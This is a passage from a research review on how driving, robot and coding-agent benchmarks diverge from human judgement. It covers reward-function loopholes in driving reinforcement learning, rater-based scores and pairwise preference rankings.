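Evidence from *Comfortably Stuck* suggests that the reward for standing still caused most of the trend. The paper's corrected score keeps nuPlan's limits, so if the limits caused the trend, it should survive the correction. Across the eight models, the correlation between comfort and driving score weakened from −0.73 to −0.42, and no negative relationship remained once the researchers adjusted for speed. However, eight models are too few to rule out a moderate trade-off.

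### When the benchmark does the steering

A planner's score can also reflect steering that the planner didn't choose. Many planners output a list of points for the car to follow, and a separate controller turns these into steering and braking. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle towards the planner's points and another towards the next point on the assigned route. It uses the route angle whenever that is smaller or the tracking error is large. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that in some scenarios the controller overrode the planner in more than half of the frames.

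They switched this off for UniAD and VAD, two widely cited planners and the only ones of the eight that use the default controller. On a ten-route subset that developers use for quick tests, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. VAD's driving score barely changed, from 52.4 to 52.5. On the same routes, a baseline that ignored all its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next route point had a default score of 48.6, close to the default scores of both planners.

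The route point had a second problem. In the training data it was typically 5 metres ahead of the car, but in testing it was typically 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 for VAD. Bringing it closer raised UniAD to 26.1 and VAD to 59.3.

Ten routes are a small sample, and a single route changes the success rate by ten percentage points. The corrections seem to have a smaller effect on the full benchmark of 220 routes, but they still put VAD ahead of UniAD. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 and VAD 46.2, whereas Zimmerlin and colleagues list the models' published scores as 45.8 and 42.4.

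### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into a list of eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, and failing any of the others is a warning of a possible fault. The team applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten of the 19 closely, mostly by writing to the authors.

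| Check | Sign of trouble | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward includes hints on how to drive as well as outcomes | 13 of 19 papers include such hints, with no sign of safeguards in the 8 examined closely |
| Preference ordering | The reward ranks two drives against a clear human consensus | 7 of 9 rewards fail |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people do | All 9 rewards fail |
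| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents repeat bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the agent drove well | All 8 papers whose authors described the process |
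| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or task definition | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that usually helps, so that the agent learns faster. One paper subtracted points for changing lanes. This is reasonable on most roads, but it discourages the agent from moving over for an unpredictable pedestrian. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely came with that guarantee.

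For the preference check, they compared two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They presume that any reasonable group of stakeholders prefers the parked car. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA gives the opposite answer. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 2 points for being fully in the wrong lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route:

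Crash halfway = 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

Staying parked = 0

Successful trip = 1000 + 3 = 1003

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Six other reward functions also give the crash a higher score than the parked car, though one of them is for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The risk check asks how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing road junctions passes the preference check. It gives 1 point for getting across, subtracts 10 for a collision, and subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds and that a waiting car runs into the 20-second limit. A successful crossing then scores 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and staying put −1. If p is the probability of success, driving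 and staying put are equally good when

−1 = 0.8 · p − 10.1 · (1 − p)

This gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving earns more reward than not driving as long as the car travels at least 0.11 km per collision. Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, that threshold is about 1 km. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American crashes 2,000 times less often than that. They had to guess some route lengths and speeds, but those guesses could be far off without changing the conclusion.

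The same checks apply to the metrics that researchers report. A car that crashes into another vehicle halfway along the route and stops there has a route completion of 50% and a driving score of about 30 under either version of CARLA's formula. A car that stays parked gets zero on both. Success rate is zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the crash from staying parked. Because none of these metrics can go below zero, staying parked never scores higher than driving, however often the car crashes.

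### From loophole to behaviour

An audit can show that a loophole exists without showing that trained agents use it. Zimmerlin and colleagues calculated the best point to stop and programmed their car to stop there, so the car did not learn this behavior. TransFuser++ learns by imitating an expert, and its training does not use the driving score. UniAD and VAD also learned by imitation, and their comfort scores were high because they got stuck.

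A reward can also rank two bad drives wrongly and still rank the best drive first. Under the 2017 CARLA reward, a successful trip is worth twice as much as a crash halfway, so an agent that can reliably reach its destination has no reason to crash. The wrong ranking matters for an agent that can't reliably get there, or one that can make progress by taking risks.

Leaving something out of a reward does not always lead to bad behaviour either. CaRL is the only model in the Bench2Drive audit trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward has no comfort term, which an auditor would have flagged as a missing attribute. After adjusting for speed, however, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found CaRL the most comfortable of the eight models. This is only one model, but it shows that an omission flagged by an audit can turn out to be harmless.

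Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loophole in any of the trained driving agents they reviewed. In a mild case, a racing car stuck to the middle of the track instead of taking a faster line, because its reward gave points for staying there. They suspect that worse cases are absent because designers work by trial and error, and a designer who sees an agent driving in circles will change the reward. This tuning removes faults that show up in the designer's own tests, but the same reward may still fail on other roads or after longer training.

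Audits can miss flaws too, because the auditor has to think of the right behaviour to compare. Bench2Drive appeared in 2024 and became the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Its comfort score had been in use for about two years before *Comfortably Stuck* came out.

### Repairing the formulas

Auditors have found fixes for many of these flaws. Two formulas remove the incentive to park early when the infraction rate is steady, and developers can recompute comfort from existing logs without rerunning the simulator. NAVSIM's second version scores driving on the wrong side of the road, which its first version did not. But some of the fixes leave part of the problem in place, and others create a new one.

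CARLA's new formula still leaves an incentive to stop early unless infractions are spread evenly along the route. Suppose a car has covered the first half without an infraction, for a score of 50, and the second half includes a junction where it usually hits two vehicles. If it completes the route and hits both, it scores 100 ÷ (1 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 41.7, so it would score higher by parking before the junction.

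The incentive to keep going is also weak for a model that crashes often. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of TransFuser++ under the new formula, without early stopping, on routes of about 12.5 km. The model had 1.65 collisions per kilometre. If every collision is counted as one with a vehicle and other infractions are ignored, the formula predicts a score of 4.4 after 1.5 km and 6.5 at the destination, so the last 11 km add only about two points. TransFuser++ actually covered 39% of its routes and also scored 4.4, so parking at 1.5 km might not have lowered its score.

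The normalised score has a different weakness. It averages infractions over distance, so a collision lowers the score less on a longer drive, though the length of the drive presumably doesn't matter to the person in the other car. With the original penalty factors, hitting one vehicle takes 40 points off a perfect score on a one-kilometre drive but only 5 on a ten-kilometre drive. With the harsher factors, it takes off 88 and 19 points respectively.

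Neither repair addresses Knox and colleagues' objection to counting progress in proportion to distance. They compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. If neither commits infractions, the two services get the same average score as each other under the old formula and under each of the new ones. Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels.

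The comfort score needed two repairs. Correcting the code alone would have left a score that still correlated with standing still at r = 0.66, and replacing the pass-or-fail check with a graded one would not have been enough either. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a study of how valid driving metrics are, rescores fixed plans with three graded versions of comfort. One version finds the quantity closest to its limit, expresses it as a fraction of that limit, and subtracts the fraction from 1. A plan that brakes at half the permitted rate, and is gentler in every other respect, scores 0.5. This version distinguishes gentle from firm braking, which a pass-or-fail check can't do, but it still gives a parked car a score of 1 because the car uses none of its limits.

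Raising the collision penalty, seemingly the simplest repair, could keep an agent from learning to drive. To require 2,000 km of driving per collision, roughly the rate Knox and colleagues use for a drunk teenager, Isele and colleagues would have to raise the penalty in their reward from 10 to about 180,000. An agent that starts out driving badly would then quickly learn to stay put and never gain the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value, but they did not test either suggestion.

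A corrected scoring formula also has to be checked against some standard. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues checked their corrected comfort score against the cars' speed, on the intuition that fast driving is less comfortable, and did not ask any passengers about comfort.

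## Scores compared with human judgement and with each other

Testing whether a metric tracks human preferences requires people to judge the behaviour it scores. Waymo, the US robotaxi company, collected such judgements for rare and difficult traffic situations in a dataset it released in 2025.

### How Waymo's raters scored driving

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded 20-second segments, with scenes such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. Software searched Waymo's driving logs for candidates, and people then removed the ordinary ones. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, about 0.03% of the driving remained after both steps.

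A rater watches the whole segment and picks the critical moment, the first frame that shows the event calling for a decision. A prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories (paths with timing) for the next five seconds. Software sorts these by driving decision, such as braking or changing lanes, and shows the rater a varied sample, usually fewer than twelve. The rater chooses three, at least one of which must be good driving. The others should handle the situation differently and may be worse.

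Each of the three trajectories starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Deductions add up, and raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. The best trajectory always scores at least 6 points, the minimum for one that Waymo regards as safe and feasible.

The deductions are weights, much like the penalty factors in CARLA's driving score. A trajectory whose only fault is a safety violation keeps 8 points, the same score as one that brakes needlessly and wastes time, but many passengers would not consider the two equally good.

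### The rater feedback score

A planner's own trajectory will rarely coincide with any of the three that the raters scored. The rater feedback score therefore measures how close it comes to them. Around each rated trajectory there is a rectangular trust region after three seconds and another after five. At speeds of 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more, the limits are:

| Time | To either side | Ahead or behind |
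|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

Below 1.4 m/s the limits are half as large, and between the two speeds they grow linearly. Inside the trust region, the planner receives the full rating. Outside it, the score decays exponentially:

Score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1)

where e is the larger of the sideways and lengthways errors, each divided by its limit. At twice the limit, a tenth of the rating remains. The highest of the three resulting scores counts at each time, the two times are averaged, and any result below 4 becomes 4.

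Suppose a car is travelling at 6.2 m/s when a pedestrian steps into the road. This speed is halfway between 1.4 and 11 m/s, so the limits are 75% of those in the table. The rater gives 10 to slowing down gently, 8 to braking harder than necessary, and 4 to driving on. The planner slows down a little more than the best trajectory. After three seconds it is 2 metres behind that trajectory, within the limit of 3 metres, and scores 10. After five seconds it is 7 metres behind, and the limit is 5.4 metres, so e is about 1.3 and the score would be 10 × 0.1^0.3, or about 5. But by then the planner is inside the trust region of the harder-braking trajectory, so it scores 8 instead. Its rater feedback score is (10 + 8) ÷ 2 = 9. If the rater had not included the harder-braking trajectory, the same plan would have scored 7.5.

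The 4-point floor hides differences at the lower end. A planner gets 4 points for exactly following a trajectory rated 2, and also for doing something sensible that the rater's three trajectories didn't cover.

The rater feedback score is therefore another proxy. It is closer to human judgement than displacement error because people supplied the ratings, but its designers chose the size of the trust regions, the rate of decay and the floor. The raters never saw the planners' trajectories, so the score is an estimate of how they would have rated them. Xu, Lin and colleagues tested the score by giving a baseline model improvements that ought to help in rare situations. Training on the new dataset, adding cameras and choosing among several sampled answers raised the score from 7.14 to 7.39 in three steps. This is reassuring, but it tested the score against the researchers' expectations. A more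 direct test would have raters score the planners' own trajectories and compare those ratings with the formula's scores.

### Displacement error and the rater score

Waymo used the dataset for a public competition. Xu, Lin and colleagues compared 19 submissions on the rater score and on average displacement error, the mean distance from the recorded drive. They found only a mild relationship between performance on the two, but they judged this from a plot and give no correlation coefficient.

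WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors, 2.8 metres, but a much lower rater score than most submissions. HMVLM, which builds on a language model that also processes images, had a larger displacement error than many others but one of the highest rater scores, 7.736. Poutine scored 7.986, the highest of the models that the paper describes in detail, but it was trained with the rater score as its reward.

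The top scores are close together. The six submissions with detailed descriptions all scored between 7.54 and 7.99 on a scale that effectively runs from 4 to 10. It is hard to tell whether a lead of 0.05 points is meaningful without knowing how much the ratings would change with different raters.

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, found that a planner's rater score could improve while its displacement error got worse. They had a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) choose the best of the planner's twelve candidate trajectories, then trained the planner to favour such choices. The rater score rose from 7.29 to 7.44, but the displacement error also rose, from 3.11 to 3.79 metres. When they first trained the planner to imitate the raters' favourite trajectories, further training on the vision-language model's preferences gave a higher rater score than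 further training on the raters' own preferences (8.16 against 8.01), but also a larger displacement error (2.88 against 2.67 metres).

The formulas explain part of this. Once a plan is inside a trust region, moving it closer to the rated trajectory reduces displacement error but leaves the rater score unchanged. A plan that matches the raters' second choice can also have a large displacement error but a good rater score.

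### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Researchers can also compare two scores with each other, without human raters. Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners that have both a PDM score from NAVSIM, which is based on a single four-second plan, and a driving score from Bench2Drive, which is measured while the planner drives. Eight planners had complete data. The last two columns show the parts of the PDM score that measure progress and the avoidance of at-fault collisions.

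| Planner | PDM score (rank) | Driving score (rank) | Progress | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) | 91.3 | 98.6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) | 88.6 | 98.5 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) | 84.3 | 99.5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) | 82.3 | 98.3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) | 81.8 | 98.1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) | 81.9 | 98.5 |
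| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) | 78.7 | 98.3 |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) | 78.8 | 97.8 |

The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) depends on the difference d between a planner's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 8 and n is 8, so ρ = 1 − 48 ÷ 504 = 0.90. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.36 between displacement error, the distance from a human's path, and the driving score over seven planners. A negative correlation is expected, since a lower error is better, but one this weak could easily be due to chance. The PDM score is clearly a better guide to driving in the simulator than displacement error.

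SafeDrive is the main exception. It has the best collision record of the eight and comes third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which they say led to timeouts and penalties for slow driving. But slow driving doesn't lower the driving score under Bench2Drive's own protocol. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtake it on Bench2Drive. It may still get stuck in traffic that reacts to it, a problem NAVSIM can't detect, but the published scores don't establish this.

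Of the parts of the PDM score, progress correlated most strongly with the driving score, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, while their progress scores ranged from 78.7 to 91.3. Because the collision scores vary so little, their lower correlation doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters less. A planner that crashed on one in five plans would presumably do badly on both benchmarks, but the sample doesn't include one.

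Eight planners are enough to show that the two rankings are related, since the probability of such a strong correlation by chance is about 0.002, but too few to show how closely. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98, and the one for collision avoidance runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so even the difference between progress and collision avoidance is uncertain. Adding the planner from *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Wang and colleagues did not include, lowers the correlation to 0.83. Its reported PDM score of 91.7 would place it third of nine on NAVSIM, and its reported driving score of 65.02 would place it sixth on Bench2Drive.

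Some of the ranks are also close to arbitrary. Wang and colleagues note that the same model's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs, and most published figures come from a single run. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt are only 2.3 points apart, so their order could change on a rerun. The planners also differ in their sensors and training data, so the correlation is weak evidence of whether raising a given planner's PDM score will also raise its driving score.

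Even a perfect correlation would show only that the two scores agree with each other. Both reward progress and penalise collisions, and neither uses people's opinions of the driving. A planner that habitually forces cyclists to brake but never hits one may do well on both.

### People against NAVSIM's extended score

Two teams, both with researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, have compared NAVSIM's extended score with human judgement. The score's weighted average gives 5 points each to progress and time to collision, and 2 points each to lane keeping and two comfort measures, for a total of 16. A plan fails the lane-keeping check if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. Suppose a delivery van blocks part of the lane. One plan moves over and passes it, with 90% of the reference progress. The other stays in the lane and creeps along behind, with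 70%. If both pass every other check, their scores are:

Passing the van = (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.84

Staying behind = (5 × 0.7 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.91

Most drivers would pass the van. But under this formula, leaving the lane costs as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, looked for situations like this. They paired a recorded human driver's trajectory with an alternative from a fixed library, and the paper's main author alone chose the better one. In 663 of the 1,166 test pairs, one trajectory keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the other 503, the two differ only in progress, and the recorded driver is the slower one.

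The extended score matched the annotator's choice in 41.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. However, Song and colleagues chose pairs on which they expected the score to fail, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary driving. For example, in the 503 pairs that differ only in progress, the score was always higher for the faster trajectory, but the annotator preferred that trajectory in 199.

The annotator preferred the recorded driver's trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%. Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict the annotator's choices, which it did with 76.0% accuracy. Always choosing the recorded driver's trajectory would have been slightly more accurate, though the model's input didn't identify which trajectory that was.

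Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, used the same test set after removing pairs they considered too ambiguous. On the remaining 862 pairs, the extended score matched the annotator's choice in 56.5% and displacement error in 70.5%. The recorded driver's trajectory has a displacement error of zero by definition, so displacement error always favours it, and 70.5% is the share of pairs in which the annotator also preferred it. The higher figure is therefore not good evidence that displacement error measures human preference better.

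The extended score's improvement from 41.4% to 56.5% probably also has a mundane explanation, which is that Sun and colleagues removed only pairs it had got wrong. They describe the removed pairs as typically involving two acceptable trajectories with slightly different progress. Judging from the numbers, they seem to have removed all 304 pairs in which the annotator had preferred a recorded driver who was merely slower, and kept all 199 in which the annotator had preferred the faster alternative. That would leave exactly 862 pairs, with the recorded driver preferred in 608 of them (70.5%).

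Sun and colleagues also collected a larger set of judgements by searching recorded human driving for segments that scored low on NAVSIM's rules and asking annotators whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. The annotators considered 84.7% of 33,577 two-second windows from these segments reasonable, so they mostly disagreed with the low scores.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the extended score was lower for unreasonable windows than for reasonable ones, using 1,083 windows, 23.3% of which the annotators considered unreasonable. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable window scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. The extended score's AUC was 57.7%, not much better than the 50% expected from random scores. These windows were again hard cases, and the extended score would presumably do much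 better if the sample included obvious crashes.

Their remedy keeps the rules but has a vision-language model decide which ones apply in each scene. In the example with the van, dropping the lane-keeping term reverses the order, with passing scoring 0.96 and staying behind 0.89. After training on human labels, this approach reached an AUC of 78.9% and matched the annotator in 82.8% of the 862 pairs. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from applying sensible rules in the wrong situations.

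### Robot arms and robots among people

The usual metric for robot arms is success rate on a fixed list of tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead let evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes. In each session, an evaluator ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice. The team collected 612 such comparisons among seven general-purpose policies.

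A preference can contain information that a success rate lacks. If two policies put the cup on the shelf, both score 100, but the evaluator may prefer the one that didn't knock over a glass on the way. Atreya and colleagues let the evaluators decide what counts as better.

Turning such choices into a ranking requires a statistical model. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy an ability θ and assumes

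P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

If policy A's ability is 1 higher than policy B's, evaluators should prefer A about 73% of the time. This assumes the same conditions for every comparison, which isn't the case when evaluators choose the tasks. On a task that is too hard for both policies, even a large difference in ability may not show. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of a task and for how well each policy suits it, and estimated them from the preferences alone.

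To check the result, the researchers ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total, and calculated a reference ranking. The ranking from pairwise preferences was closer to this reference than the ranking from conventional testing at one site. This supports the method but doesn't show how much asking for preferences helped, because conventional tests also cover fewer tasks and places. The wider coverage may account for much of the improvement.

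Success rate is even less informative for robots that move among people. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) points out that even a crude navigation program will rarely hit anyone, because people get out of the way. A robot that annoys people can therefore have the same collision count as one that doesn't.

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, compared a wider range of metrics with people's ratings. They recorded three runs of a wheeled robot in each of eight situations, such as passing a person in a corridor or turning a blind corner. For each of the 24 runs, they computed eleven metrics, including time to the goal, path length, distance to the nearest person and the share of time spent in people's personal space. Seventy participants from Italy, Spain and France then watched overhead animations of the runs and rated the robot from 1 to 5 on unobtrusiveness,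 friendliness, smoothness and how early it moved to avoid people.

The team grouped the runs once by their metrics and once by their ratings, and checked how well the groups matched. They repeated this for all 2,047 combinations of the eleven metrics. They concluded that existing metrics capture some aspects of the robot's behaviour, but "important subjective factors remain insufficiently represented". With 2,047 combinations and only 24 runs, some combinations will match the ratings well by luck, so any set that does well here needs testing on new runs. The participants watched moving shapes on a screen, and might have felt differently with a real robot coming towards them.

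*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) proposes learning a metric directly from people's ratings of whole trajectories. Researchers would then not have to guess which distances and speeds matter to people. Like Waymo's rater score, the metric would still be a proxy, and could fail on behaviour unlike anything the raters saw.

### Code that passes the tests

The software counterpart of success rate is the share of tasks on which an agent's code passes automated tests. The evaluation organisation METR has compared this share with the judgement of code reviewers.

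In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers considered none of it ready to merge into the projects. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix even the code that passed.

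A larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents and decided whether they would accept them. They also reviewed 47 human contributions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests. On average, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

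The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. But the reason for the gap applies to other agents too. Tests check whether the code works, while maintainers also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project.

### How far judges agree

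Human judgements mostly match scores when one of the behaviours being compared is an outright failure, such as code that doesn't work or a car that crashes. They match less well when behaviour passes the basic checks or breaks a rule for a good reason. As agents improve, more of their behaviour falls into this second group, so a metric that once separated good agents from bad ones can become less useful.

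People also disagree about such behaviour, which limits how well any score can match their judgements. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human contributions that their projects had previously accepted. Some of these rejections may be due to missing context or stricter standards than in the past, but they suggest that a single reviewer's decision is quite noisy. Without an adjustment, the comparison would have attributed all of these effects to the agents.

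For robots among people, Trepella and colleagues tested whether the ratings differed between the three runs of each situation. They differed in all eight situations (p < 0.01 in each). The participants therefore agreed to some extent on which runs were better, but with 70 raters, average ratings can differ significantly even when individuals disagree a lot.

There is less evidence for driving. Waymo's paper gives no figure for how often two raters agree, and Xu, Jerfel and colleagues warn that its preference labels can be noisy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one annotator and did not measure agreement. Some of their results suggest that the written guideline affected the annotator's choices. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the annotator in 55% of the test pairs with a general prompt, and reached 82% with instructions based on the guideline for pairs that differ only in progress,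 though the two figures may not cover the same pairs. A second expert who had not seen the guideline might have chosen differently.

This makes the driving percentages hard to interpret. A score that matches the annotator on 56.5% of the pairs is poor if a second driver would match on 95%, but if a second driver would match on only 65%, most of the apparent error would be ordinary disagreement between people. A second set of labels for the same pairs would settle this, and it would not take long to collect because there are only 1,166 pairs.

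## Experiments that use the metric as the reward

In earlier work, designers usually wrote a separate reward formula that was easier to learn from than the task metric, hoping that an agent that did well on the formula would also do well on the metric. Peng and colleagues' remark that earlier work had used task metrics as rewards is therefore only roughly true. Several recent papers do reward the benchmark score itself, or something very close to it.

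Success rate is hard to use directly as a reward because it gives an untrained driving policy almost no feedback. If the reward is 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, the policy gets 0 on practically every attempt, and the reward doesn't distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator, lists such sparse rewards among the field's persistent problems.

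### Two hand-built rewards

The reward in the MetaDrive simulator stays close to the metric, because nearly all of it comes from the one point given per metre of forward movement. The small speed bonus also effectively rewards distance, because a car driving half as fast earns half as much per step but takes twice as many steps to finish the route. (Driving faster is still better if the algorithm discounts later rewards.) A crash deducts only as much as five metres of driving earns, but if it ends the episode, the car also loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route.

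The reward for Roach, a CARLA planner from 2021, is further from the metric. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a sum of terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and orientation. Hand-written driving rules calculate these desired values at every step, so the agent gets plenty of feedback but learns the rules' mistakes. For example, the rules dictate exactly where the car must change lanes, and the episode ends if it strays more than 3.5 metres from the prescribed lane. If another car is in the way, the agent has to stop and wait, even on a motorway. Jaeger and colleagues observed that it often failed to stop and caused a collision.

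They also found a loophole at traffic lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Suppose the speed term gives 1 point per second at the desired speed and nothing for standing still when the car should drive. At a light that is red for 40 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moves earns 40 of 50 possible points per cycle, and it can't crash. A car early in training that drives on and crashes after 30 seconds earns at most 30 points in total.

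After about two million training steps, a Roach agent had learned to wait at a green light. In many training runs the agent eventually stopped doing this, but traces of the habit remained. One fully trained agent slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and accelerated again after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume it was trying to catch the next red light.

Route completion doesn't reward a car for waiting, so in this case the hand-built reward is worse than the metric it replaces. We can conclude this without trusting the driving score, because hardly any passenger wants a car to wait at a green light.

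### A reward built from route completion

CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues propose, learns from a much simpler reward:

Reward per step = (percentage of the route covered in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for minor faults. Driving on the wrong side of the road sets the reward to 0, and a car that is 4 km/h over the speed limit earns half. Serious faults, such as a collision or running a red light, end the episode. The term T deducts 1 more point for those two faults and 0 for the others.

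Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for this design. First, the total reward is finite. A route has only 100 percentage points to give, so an agent can't collect points forever by waiting. Second, the reward specifies what the car should achieve, not how, so it needs no rule-based planner. A factor that penalises distance from the lane centre comes close to breaking this principle, but the agent ignored lanes without it. Third, the reward and the metric have the same optimum, in line with Knox and colleagues' advice to match the two. A car that completes its route without any fault earns the maximum reward and a driving score of 100.

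The driving score on CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0 and CaRL's reward have the same optimum, but they can rate imperfect drives differently. Suppose two cars each hit one vehicle, one after 10% of the route and the other after 90%, and both would otherwise drive faultlessly. On Leaderboard 2.0, each car can continue to the destination and score 60. Under CaRL's reward, the episode ends at the collision, and the cars score 9 and 89.

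The reward also fails Knox and colleagues' preference check, because a car that crashes halfway earns 49 points while one that stays parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that an agent that still drives badly isn't punished for setting off. They rely on the loss of reward for the rest of the route to teach it to avoid crashes.

CaRL's reward includes a comfort factor, which cuts the reward by up to half when the car exceeds limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. CaRL's good comfort result in the audit by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore doesn't show that leaving comfort out of the reward is harmless.

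### Batch size and scale

Jaeger and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent drives for a while, then the algorithm divides the recorded steps into mini-batches and adjusts the network once per mini-batch. Larger mini-batches make each adjustment less noisy and let more simulators run in parallel. The table shows the average driving score over five training runs on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes that are 1 to 2 km long.

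| Reward | 256 steps per mini-batch | 1,024 steps per mini-batch |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With small mini-batches, the hand-built Roach reward was clearly better, which helps explain why researchers had preferred such rewards. With larger ones, the agent trained on this reward didn't drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car in the right place already earns the points for position and orientation. By the end of training, the agent had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that the less noisy updates from larger mini-batches make it harder to escape such a local optimum.

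Jaeger and colleagues then trained CaRL on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with mini-batches of 16,384, and its driving score reached 64. Roach scored 22 with its original settings. Most of this difference doesn't come directly from the simple reward, which mainly helped by making the large run possible. Better PPO settings alone had raised Roach to about 34, and at 10 million steps the best result with the simple reward was only 4 points higher, a lead that could be due to chance. The rest came with more data and a wider view of the surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues report no 300-million-step run with the Roach reward, though one might have worked with small mini-batches and much more time.

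On the same routes, PlanT, which learns by imitation, scored 62. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with advance information about the staged hazards, scored 73. All of these planners get the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, so they don't have to recognise anything in camera images. CaRL completed only 82% of its routes on average, compared with 96% for PlanT, even though CaRL's reward consists mostly of route completion. It often missed motorway exits. It still scored higher than PlanT because it had fewer collisions. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) have since reported a new best result on longest6 v2, also with a simple reward.

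### The same reward on nuPlan

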